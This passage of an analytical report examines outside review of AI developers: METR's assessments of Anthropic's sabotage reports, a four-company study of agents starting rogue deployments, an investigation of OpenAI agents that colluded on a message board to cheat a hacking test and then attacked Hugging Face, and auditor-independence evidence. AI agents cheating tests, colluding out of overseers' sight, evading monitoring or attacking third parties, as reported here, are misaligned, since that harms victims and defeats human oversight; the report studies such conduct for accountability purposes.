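The March review was also based partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but a developer does not have it when deciding whether to release the next one. It is also weak evidence about a model the company uses only internally. If METR had reviewed Opus 4.6 before the release, it might have reached a different conclusion from the same report.

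METR's main disagreement in March was about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. It suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial scenarios, and was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during this review. In one, it disclosed that an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could complete hidden tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's performance was probably worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the company's other experiments. An outsider who saw only the corrected score could not have drawn the second conclusion. METR describes no staff interviews or assurance checklist in either of these reviews, so they were less thorough in those respects than the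 one in October.

Anthropic revised its sabotage report after reading METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Both significant issues concerned Anthropic's reasoning. METR had objected that the company considered too few ways training could give a model bad goals, and that it did not say clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. A developer can resolve criticisms like these by rewriting its report, without making the model or its safeguards any safer, so a fall in the number of issues is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

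METR published reviews of both versions of the report, and METR (2026) recommends the review of the version it first received. It did the same in May, when it wrote an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its description of the survey. This lets readers see how much the developer had to correct after outsiders got involved.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from both of METR's reviews and veto their publication. It vetoed neither and made one redaction, which led METR to reword a minor point about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR could say publicly that it was conducting the reviews, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to give developers only a right to redact.

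### One report on four developers

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than starting from a risk report that a developer had already written. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI.

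METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected that to change substantially in the following months. The message board that OpenAI's agents shared in July was uncomfortably close to what METR had described, though not quite the same, because the agents were running in an authorised test.

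METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

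METR also says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. This must have made it easier to persuade companies to join, but it makes the list of participants hard to interpret. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a damning private report, the public would have seen the same four names and perhaps a more reassuring conclusion. METR does not say that this happened.

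The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the public report only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and admits that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note in the text. METR says it objected to redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

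For the same reason, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful reviewer might do that anyway. It is more worrying that METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety. This may have helped persuade four rivals to take part together, but it makes the report much less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know which company is least careful.

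METR stands by its conclusions and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its summary doesn't mention any changes the companies made because of the first one, and the public can't tell whether the private reports led to any.

### Six days at OpenAI

Soon after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, METR called on developers to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to conduct or at least review these investigations. OpenAI then allowed a narrow outside investigation of the breach.

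METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and provided about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

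*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents used the message board to help one another cheat in a hacking test, and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's scoring worked, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an internal model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent.

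These findings are valuable because outsiders read the agents' reasoning for themselves. Otherwise, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to explain why its own models had attacked another company. But the findings are almost entirely about the agents. The agreement with OpenAI excluded from the review the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The seven-day window also excluded later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

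The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task, so they cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June or say whether its remedies will work. Greenblatt says the investigation partly informed OpenAI's report, but he does not credit the investigation with any particular change at the company.

The review's narrow scope left out the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI's managers. Three people with six days would probably have produced superficial answers if they had tried to cover everything, but a second team could have studied how staff handled the warnings while the first read the transcripts.

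### Biological risks and longer stays

No single outside organisation is qualified to review a whole risk report. METR did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and says it lacks the relevant expertise. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that has assessed several models for biological risks before their release, is better qualified to review them. It follows published principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It has also carried out a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. Such reviews depend on confidential test data and answers to follow-up questions.

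Dividing a report among specialist reviewers can leave gaps in the review. Anthropic assumed that if AI could not yet automate AI research, it was also unlikely to automate dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, and did not investigate deeply because it knew too little about those fields. A biologist who reviewed only the sections on weapons might never consider whether the assumption was correct.

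Outsiders have also worked inside developers for longer than the six days at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and one at OpenAI, published in October. In both, outsiders tested the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. A METR employee did the work at Anthropic, and someone from Redwood joined METR at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee initiated the earlier exercise, according to METR, six months before the company promised outside evaluators permanent access. METR has since also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

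### Who took part and what they judged

None of METR's five reviews had a joint team of insiders, outsiders and stakeholders. In the three reviews of Anthropic's reports, insiders made the company's case and outsiders assessed it in a separate document. In the other two, insiders supplied evidence and outsiders drew the conclusions. None of the three investigators came from Hugging Face, which had an obvious interest in how OpenAI's agents came to attack it. The reviews are some evidence that insiders and outsiders can work together productively, but they cannot show whether giving insiders or stakeholders a vote would have improved the findings.

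The main conclusions were also mostly about models. The Anthropic reviews assessed how likely particular models were to contribute to a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face investigation examined what a group of agents had done. The report on four developers covered processes in more depth, because the companies' monitoring partly determined whether agents could start a rogue deployment. None of the five was a compliance review. The Anthropic reviews were closer to adequacy reviews, though they assessed the company's argument about specific models more than the framework itself.

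METR's most detailed findings about a process concerned Anthropic's staff survey, and they may stay useful longer than its conclusion about the model. The May review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic already had when METR published. But the advice to offer employees an answer lower than "less than 50 percent" applies to any model Anthropic surveys its staff about.

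## Bias among insiders

Anthropic's staff survey favoured the answer the company expected, though nobody involved appears to have lied. Insiders on a mixed review team can also distort its findings without meaning to. They may judge their own work, feel loyal to colleagues, depend on managers for pay and promotion, control what outsiders see, or share their colleagues' assumptions. A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

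### How insiders' judgement goes wrong

Suppose the engineer who set the alert threshold for Larch's monitors joins a review of those monitors. She will probably test the threshold against the attacks she had in mind when she set it. If she never thought of a certain kind of attack, it will be missing from both the design and the review, however honest she is.

Loyalty can affect the wording of a report as well as its facts. An insider from another team may learn that a friend left a severe alert open for two hours while he looked after a sick child. She knows he is a careful engineer, so she writes "delayed response" where a stranger would write that nobody was watching the model. The kinder wording is fair to him, but it hides that the developer had no second person on call.

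An insider may depend on her manager for her bonus, her next project and her job. If she also owns shares in the developer, a finding that delays a release could cost her money even without pressure from a manager. These incentives may lead her to find reasons to describe a serious fault as minor.

Insiders can also bias a review by limiting its scope before it starts. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, describes friction inside OpenAI over METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders could not view the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he had raised concerns that METR would not get enough access.

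Protecting trade secrets is legitimate, and Glaese may not have wanted to hide anything else. But outsiders who can't see the withheld material can't easily tell whether a restriction protects trade secrets or shields a manager. Limits on whom they may interview create the same difficulty, and thezvi criticises such limits in OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors.

### How damage became normal before the Challenger accident

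Shared assumptions are harder to notice because hardly anyone in the organisation questions them. The best-known study of this problem is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber rings failed to seal.

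Engineers had first seen gas damage to such a ring in 1981. Their design did not allow for any, so they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a sufficient safety margin, and accepted the risk. The next safe flight seemed to confirm their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers had come to judge the damage by what earlier flights had survived rather than by the original design.

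Vaughan argued that managers largely followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly break the safety rules to keep to a schedule. A reviewer checking for compliance might therefore have found every analysis and signature in the right file. Judging whether the procedures were adequate would have required asking why the O-rings were being damaged at all.

However, some insiders objected. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. Familiarity with the damage helps explain why the objection seemed weak to the people who heard it, but the engineers also lacked the authority to stop the launch.

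The same thing could happen at Larch's developer. Suppose copies of Larch break the rules during a test in March by leaving a few notes for one another. Staff read the notes, find nothing harmful and let the test continue. By June the copies are leaving a hundred times as many, but the engineer on call compares the number with May's and sees only a small increase. A reviewer at OpenAI could likewise ask whether earlier oddities that proved harmless had made staff less worried about the agents' message board.

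Adding more insiders to the review does little to solve this problem. Suppose each of five employees would miss 30 percent of faults. If their mistakes were unrelated, all five would miss the same fault only about once in 400 cases. But if an assumption shared by everyone at the company hides 20 percent of faults, the team will miss at least that 20 percent however many employees join it. Adding an outsider who misses half of all faults, including half of the hidden ones, would reduce the share of faults the team misses to about 10 percent. She would help more than a sixth employee would, even though she misses more faults than any of the insiders.

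### Pressure on internal auditors

Internal auditors provide some of the best evidence on how employers influence insiders, because finding fault with their employer is part of their job. Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, studied them for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, surveying about 500 heads of internal audit in North America and holding interviews and focus groups.

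*Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) reports that nearly 55 percent of respondents recalled being told at least once to omit or modify an important finding. Forty-nine percent had been told to stay out of a high-risk area, and nearly 32 percent had been ordered to examine a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody. Some of the pressure was overt, including physical threats and threats of dismissal, and some came through cuts to the auditors' staff and budgets.

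The people applying this pressure may believe they are doing the right thing. In her slides on the study, Miller defines political pressure to include attempts by leaders "to protect an organization" as well as attempts to benefit themselves. A manager at Larch's developer might think a harsh finding would help a less careful competitor.

These figures do not measure how often auditors gave in. "At least once" may cover a career of several decades, and people with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer. Richard Chambers, then head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told the Journal of Accountancy that he would not call such pressure commonplace, but "not that uncommon, either".

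The institute's much larger 2015 global survey produced a lower figure. It had 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, 26 percent of them heads of internal audit and 44 percent ordinary staff. According to the magazine CFO, 23 percent reported pressure to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed to be valid, and another 11 percent preferred not to answer. Rittenberg added the two groups to get a "pressure score" of 34 percent. This is an upper limit, since some people may have had other reasons for not answering. Among those who answered, the figure was about 26 percent. Rittenberg writes in *Ethics and Pressure* that auditors who resist sometimes face pay cuts, involuntary transfers or dismissal.

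Internal auditors at least have a professional code of ethics and, in well-run companies, direct access to the board. A safety engineer who spends a month on a review team may have neither, and then goes back to work for the same manager. She is probably easier to influence than the people in these surveys.

### When external auditors may use internal ones

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much help to accept from insiders. The international standard ISA 610 covers two kinds of help, as its British version, the FRC's *Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), explains. External auditors can use the internal audit department's existing work as evidence. They can also use "direct assistance", in which internal auditors carry out tasks under the external auditor's direction, supervision and review.

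Before relying on an internal audit department's existing work, external auditors must consider whether the department is objective, competent and systematic. For internal auditors to assist the external auditor directly, the international standard also requires that the law permit it and that they face no significant threats to their objectivity. The company must agree in writing to let them follow the external auditor's instructions without interfering. They may not be given tasks that require significant judgement or be asked to check their own department's work. The external auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

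An internal auditor at Larch's developer could match 300 alerts to the times when staff paused the model, but she could not decide whether the pauses came soon enough.

In June 2013 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, banned direct assistance for financial periods ending on or after 15 June 2014. It presented the ban as a way to prevent conflicts of interest and give investors more confidence in audits (FRC 2013). Its previous guidance had allowed the practice with safeguards. According to The Accountant, the regulator had concluded that the practice was contrary to the principle of independence, and the board member Nick Land said that using internal auditors directly meant "agreeing lower independence standards". The FRC had pointed out earlier that year that a ban would not conflict with the international standard.

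Accountancy Age's *FRC draws line between internal and external audit staff* (2013) quotes some accountants who disagreed, saying that help from internal auditors was not a "real threat" to independence and had not worried companies' stakeholders. They had a point, because a supervised helper who only collects invoices has few chances to change the auditor's opinion. But she may notice a suspicious invoice and decide not to mention it, and her supervisor might never know.

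Under the British rules, a review team would have no insiders, though the outsiders could read and retest insiders' earlier work. Excluding insiders would probably harm an AI review more than a financial audit, because an experienced accountant can understand most companies' invoices, while an outsider may need weeks to learn how one developer's monitors work. The international rules seem a better starting point for AI developers, especially the ban on insiders making significant judgements and the company's written promise not to interfere.

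### What insiders find that visitors miss

Insiders may also be the harshest critics on the team. They know which promises the company has quietly dropped, they have to work with the unsafe system after the external reviewers leave, and they don't need the company to hire them for the next review. A permanent internal team can watch a problem develop. An external reviewer who visits once a year might see only that Larch's engineers closed 200 alerts in March, while an internal auditor may have heard them joke in February that nobody reads the alerts any more.

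In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the American telecommunications company WorldCom, and her team discovered that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not reported this. The chairman of the board's audit committee was reluctant to call a meeting about it. According to Internal Auditor's *When audit committees want to hear no evil from internal audit*, he told Cooper, "I'm about to blow up this company." Her case shows that internal auditors can expose misconduct by their own employer, but it does not show how often they do, because the public rarely hears about those who keep quiet.

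Supporters of internal auditing made a similar case for AI before most developers had safety frameworks. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a company's own auditors examine an AI system while colleagues were still building it. The auditors would set the scope, identify the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and then consider whether the company should release it. Insiders could see training data and unfinished versions that outsiders could not, and could act before the product harmed anyone. The paper also recognised that internal auditors share their employer's interests. The argument from access is now weaker because embedded evaluators may see some of the same material.

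Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), argues for a permanent department that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. The department could find ineffective risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that it would slow down some work, that senior managers might capture it, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise bad practice. His argument is strongest on how the department could inform the board. At Anthropic, for example, an internal auditor could give directors a second account of the risk assessments that executives approve.

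Some OpenAI employees seem to have recognised a serious problem before any outsider did. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

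If this account is right, the two employees had found the gap that made the breach harder to detect, but they needed someone with the power to act on it. A review team that included one of them could have learned about the gap early, if she felt safe enough to mention it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been trying to persuade AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang had campaigned for slower development of the most advanced AI.

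The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team later asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of giving information about its model designs to Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators. Security officers found that some of them had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

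OpenAI's first statement accused the three safety researchers it had fired of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). A longer statement on 9 October referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said the three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

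The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to talk to him and removed company secrets first.

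Wang says OpenAI gave her another reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

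The public cannot tell who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may have evidence that it can't legally publish. But it has not made a specific public accusation that the researchers could answer. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as victims of retaliation. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two disputed cases are too few to establish a pattern of retaliation, but they are a good reason for someone independent to examine the evidence.

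The dismissals may discourage staff from helping reviewers even if OpenAI's account is true. Korbak lost his job about five weeks after METR published its findings, and his colleagues cannot check whether the two events are connected. Balesni told CNBC that former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as fearing that employees will not "tell the auditors what's really going on". These are second-hand reports from one side of the dispute, but such caution would be sensible for staff who do not know the rules.

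*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the three researchers' request that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this. When it gave METR staff employee-like access, it told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Such a list is much easier for employees to follow than a general duty to protect sensitive information.

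### Testing the safeguards

Choosing insiders from other units would keep the engineer who designed Larch's monitors from reviewing them. A colleague from the payments team would be less attached to the monitors, but she has the same chief executive, may own the same kind of shares, and probably holds many of the same beliefs about the company. She also knows less about the monitors. If only four people understand them, the review team should interview those people as witnesses instead of making them members.

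A rule against voting on one's own work is hard to apply. An insider who designed the monitors might abstain from voting on the finding about them, then vote on whether understaffing caused the failure, which affects how much blame she receives. Two insiders can also judge each other's work leniently. It would be simpler to adopt the principle behind ISA 610 and leave all significant judgements to outsiders.

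Written dissent helps protect outsiders whom the rest of the team might outvote. It does less for an insider, because her manager will read it and see her name. She could instead send her observations to the outside leader before the team discusses the evidence, much as Bröckerhoff and Kipnis wrote separate notes in Kazakhstan. The leader would then have a record of what the insider thought before anyone could change her mind.

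Reviewers should insist on interviewing staff without their managers present, but a manager may still guess who said what. If only three engineers knew about a fault and the report describes it, each of them is an obvious suspect. Reviewers should also interview many people who have nothing to report, so that an invitation does not single anyone out. Whenever possible, they should cite a document that proves the same point instead of citing the person.

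A promise not to retaliate is very hard to enforce, because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged AI companies to promise not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). House Democrats made a similar request of OpenAI's chief executive in October 2026.

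Under a stronger safeguard, a developer that dismissed or demoted a review participant within two years of the review would have to justify the decision in writing. An independent person with access to the evidence would then decide whether the reason was genuine. The developer could still dismiss somebody who leaked its secrets, and an independent finding would help it answer a false accusation of retaliation.

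The board could receive these decisions, but it should not be the only safeguard. Rittenberg and Miller advise internal auditors to build strong relationships with the board and its audit committee, yet Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy that ineffective audit committees were sometimes to blame for the problems. WorldCom's chairman eventually called the meeting that Cooper wanted, but a more timid chairman might have kept putting it off.

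Even if all of these measures work, the team could still miss an assumption that every insider shares. Before outsiders learn what the company regards as normal, they can reduce that risk by writing down what should never happen. The rules forbid copies of Larch from leaving one another notes, so the outsiders would compare June's total with zero. Staff would then have to explain why they had accepted the first note in March.

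## Conflicts of interest among outsiders

Outsiders on a review team do not report to the developer's managers, but they may still depend on the developer for money, access to its models or their next job. A rule that removes one of these ties can leave the others in place.

### How outsiders come to depend on a developer

The most obvious conflict of interest is payment. An evaluation firm that earns most of its income from Larch's developer has good reason to avoid losing that client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many assessors are small organisations, which makes them especially vulnerable to this pressure. Individual reviewers can also have a financial interest, since some used to work for AI companies and still own shares they cannot yet sell.

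A developer that selects its reviewer can bias the result even when every candidate is honest. Suppose Larch's monitors miss 5 percent of attempted breaches. Five firms would each estimate this rate without bias, but their methods differ, so their estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the developer can tell from the firms' earlier work which one will produce the lowest figure, it can expect an estimate of about 3.8 percent, compared with an average of 5 percent from a firm chosen at random.

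A reviewer may also have other business with the developer. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. A firm in that position risks losing both the audit and the consulting work if it reports problems.

Evaluators who take no money from a developer still need its permission to study an unreleased model, and a research group that loses this permission may have to abandon much of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

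A reviewer may hope that the developer will hire her, and the owners of an evaluation firm may hope that the developer will buy the firm. Neither prospect appears in the firm's accounts, and either can be worth far more than the firm's fee.

Friendships and shared funders are harder to avoid because the field is small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Barring anyone who knows somebody at the developer would therefore exclude many of the best reviewers.

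Rivalry and hostility can make a review too harsh. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. If OpenAI made a similar arrangement, Hugging Face's staff would be judging the company whose agents broke into their systems. They might be more thorough than anyone else, but they might also treat an ambiguous record as proof of negligence. Adding an overly friendly reviewer would not solve this, because there is no reason to expect the two biases to be equally strong.

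### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India that required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's regulator.

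The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated about a fifth of the measurements as back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine particles in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters reduced theirs most.

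Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that the old system's problem was mainly its incentives, and that replacing dishonest auditors would not have been enough. However, the new rules changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks.

The result is a strong reason to worry when an AI developer chooses and pays its own reviewer. It is weaker evidence about unpaid reviewers, who have different reasons to be lenient. Back-checks would also be harder. A technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether Larch has dangerous goals.

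A second reviewer could recheck some findings about a developer's processes, much as they could recheck pollution readings. Examples include how long engineers took to pause a test and whether the monitors were running at the time.

The effect on the factories may not carry over to AI developers, because the factories faced a regulator that could punish them for a bad report. A developer that faces no such penalty may receive a more truthful review and still change nothing.

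### Auditors who return to the same factory

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supplied international companies, looking for features of the audits that predicted how many violations the auditors reported. The auditors checked whether the factories complied with standards on matters such as working hours and safety.

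Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the same factory before. Experienced and well-trained teams reported more violations, and so did teams that included at least one woman.

This study was observational. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from others, and a factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it corrected some after the first. Statistical adjustments can reduce such problems but can't rule them out. The finding about payment is more convincing because it agrees with the experiment in Gujarat.

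The findings on familiarity and experience have conflicting implications for AI developers. An embedded evaluator is useful largely because she gets to know the company, but she may become more lenient as she does. If Larch's reviewers need three months to understand its monitoring system, replacing the whole team every year would use up a quarter of its time. Reviewers could instead serve for two years, with half of them replaced each year, so that the team always includes some people who know the system and some who are not yet used to it.

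### Bias that auditors do not notice

Many rules on conflicts of interest assume that a reviewer knows the truth and may be tempted to misreport it. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether a conflict also changes what people privately believe.

In one experiment, participants valued a fictional company from the same information. Some acted as auditor for the seller, who wanted a high valuation, and others for a buyer, who wanted a low one. Each auditor gave a public valuation and a private one, which the researchers rewarded for accuracy. The private valuations also leaned towards the client's side. They should have been neutral if the auditors were only trying to please their clients, so the result suggests that the auditors believed their own biased judgements.

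A role-play about a fictional company cannot show how large this effect would be among professional evaluators, who follow set methods and have critics reading their work. They should still worry about it, because they often judge questions with no clear answer. A reviewer who must decide whether the risk from Larch is "low" or "very low" has much more room to favour the developer in good faith than one who counts alerts.

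The experiment also casts doubt on disclosure as a remedy. A reviewer who discloses that she used to work for the developer helps readers decide how much to trust her, but disclosure does not correct her judgement, and readers can't correct for her bias if they don't know how large it is.

### METR's access, credits and friendships

METR relies on donations and does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. METR says it has received money from foundations, private donors and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the most advanced AI developers.

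METR uses a significant number of free tokens, or credits for running AI models, from developers. Some are necessary for an assessment, since METR could not test the model Larch without running it. But METR also uses the tokens for its other research and for engineering, which makes them more like a payment in kind. It would help readers if METR published what the tokens would have cost.

NPR reports that METR disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, because it has access to unreleased models and free computing. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people directly involved in the project in question had close friends or other personal ties at those companies. METR says it controls its own research methods, reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest. Its policy is meant to balance the skills it needs against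 possible bias.

These incentives have had some effect. METR was sparing with its objections in its report on four developers, partly to preserve good relations. But it also published serious criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey and experiments, which a reviewer under a developer's control would have been unlikely to do.

METR also advises companies on their safety frameworks, according to its 2025 progress report. This could create a conflict of interest if METR later reviews those companies, even if the advice was unpaid. If METR had suggested the rule for pausing tests of Larch, another organisation should judge whether that rule is adequate.

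Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust an oil inspector with comparable ties to BP and Shell. He also quotes METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict.

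The comparison is a useful challenge, but it does not show which way the funding would bias a result. A donor with shares in Anthropic could lose money if METR found a serious danger, while one who gives because he fears an AI catastrophe might be disappointed if METR found none. METR's list of donors is long, which may reduce each donor's influence, but it does not show how much each gave. Publishing the amounts and the donors' main investments in AI would make it easier to judge Bak-Coleman's objection.

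### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Accenture has a much clearer commercial conflict because Anthropic pays it directly for embedded evaluation, according to Tom's Guide. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. Anthropic has also discussed pilot projects with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

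Nine months before naming Accenture as an evaluator, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. About 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive called this "our largest ever deployment". The companies also planned to sell joint products to banks, hospitals and governments.

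Accenture earns money when its customers trust Claude. If Faculty reported that Anthropic could not reliably control its models, Accenture's salespeople would have to explain why they were still recommending those models. Anthropic could also be reluctant to act on the report if doing so would damage the joint business.

The press releases announcing the evaluation did not address this conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. In its October statement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The same statement lists Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic has acknowledged that the field has not settled how to fund such work.

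Accenture could argue that it is too large to need Anthropic's fees to survive. That makes it less vulnerable than a small firm with one client, but size did not keep Arthur Andersen independent. Size matters less than how much the people responsible for the evaluation gain from the partnership. Accenture could keep Faculty's pay and promotions separate from sales of Claude and let an outside body confirm this. A nonprofit that does no business with Anthropic could also repeat some of Faculty's work.

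### Goodfire's two suitors

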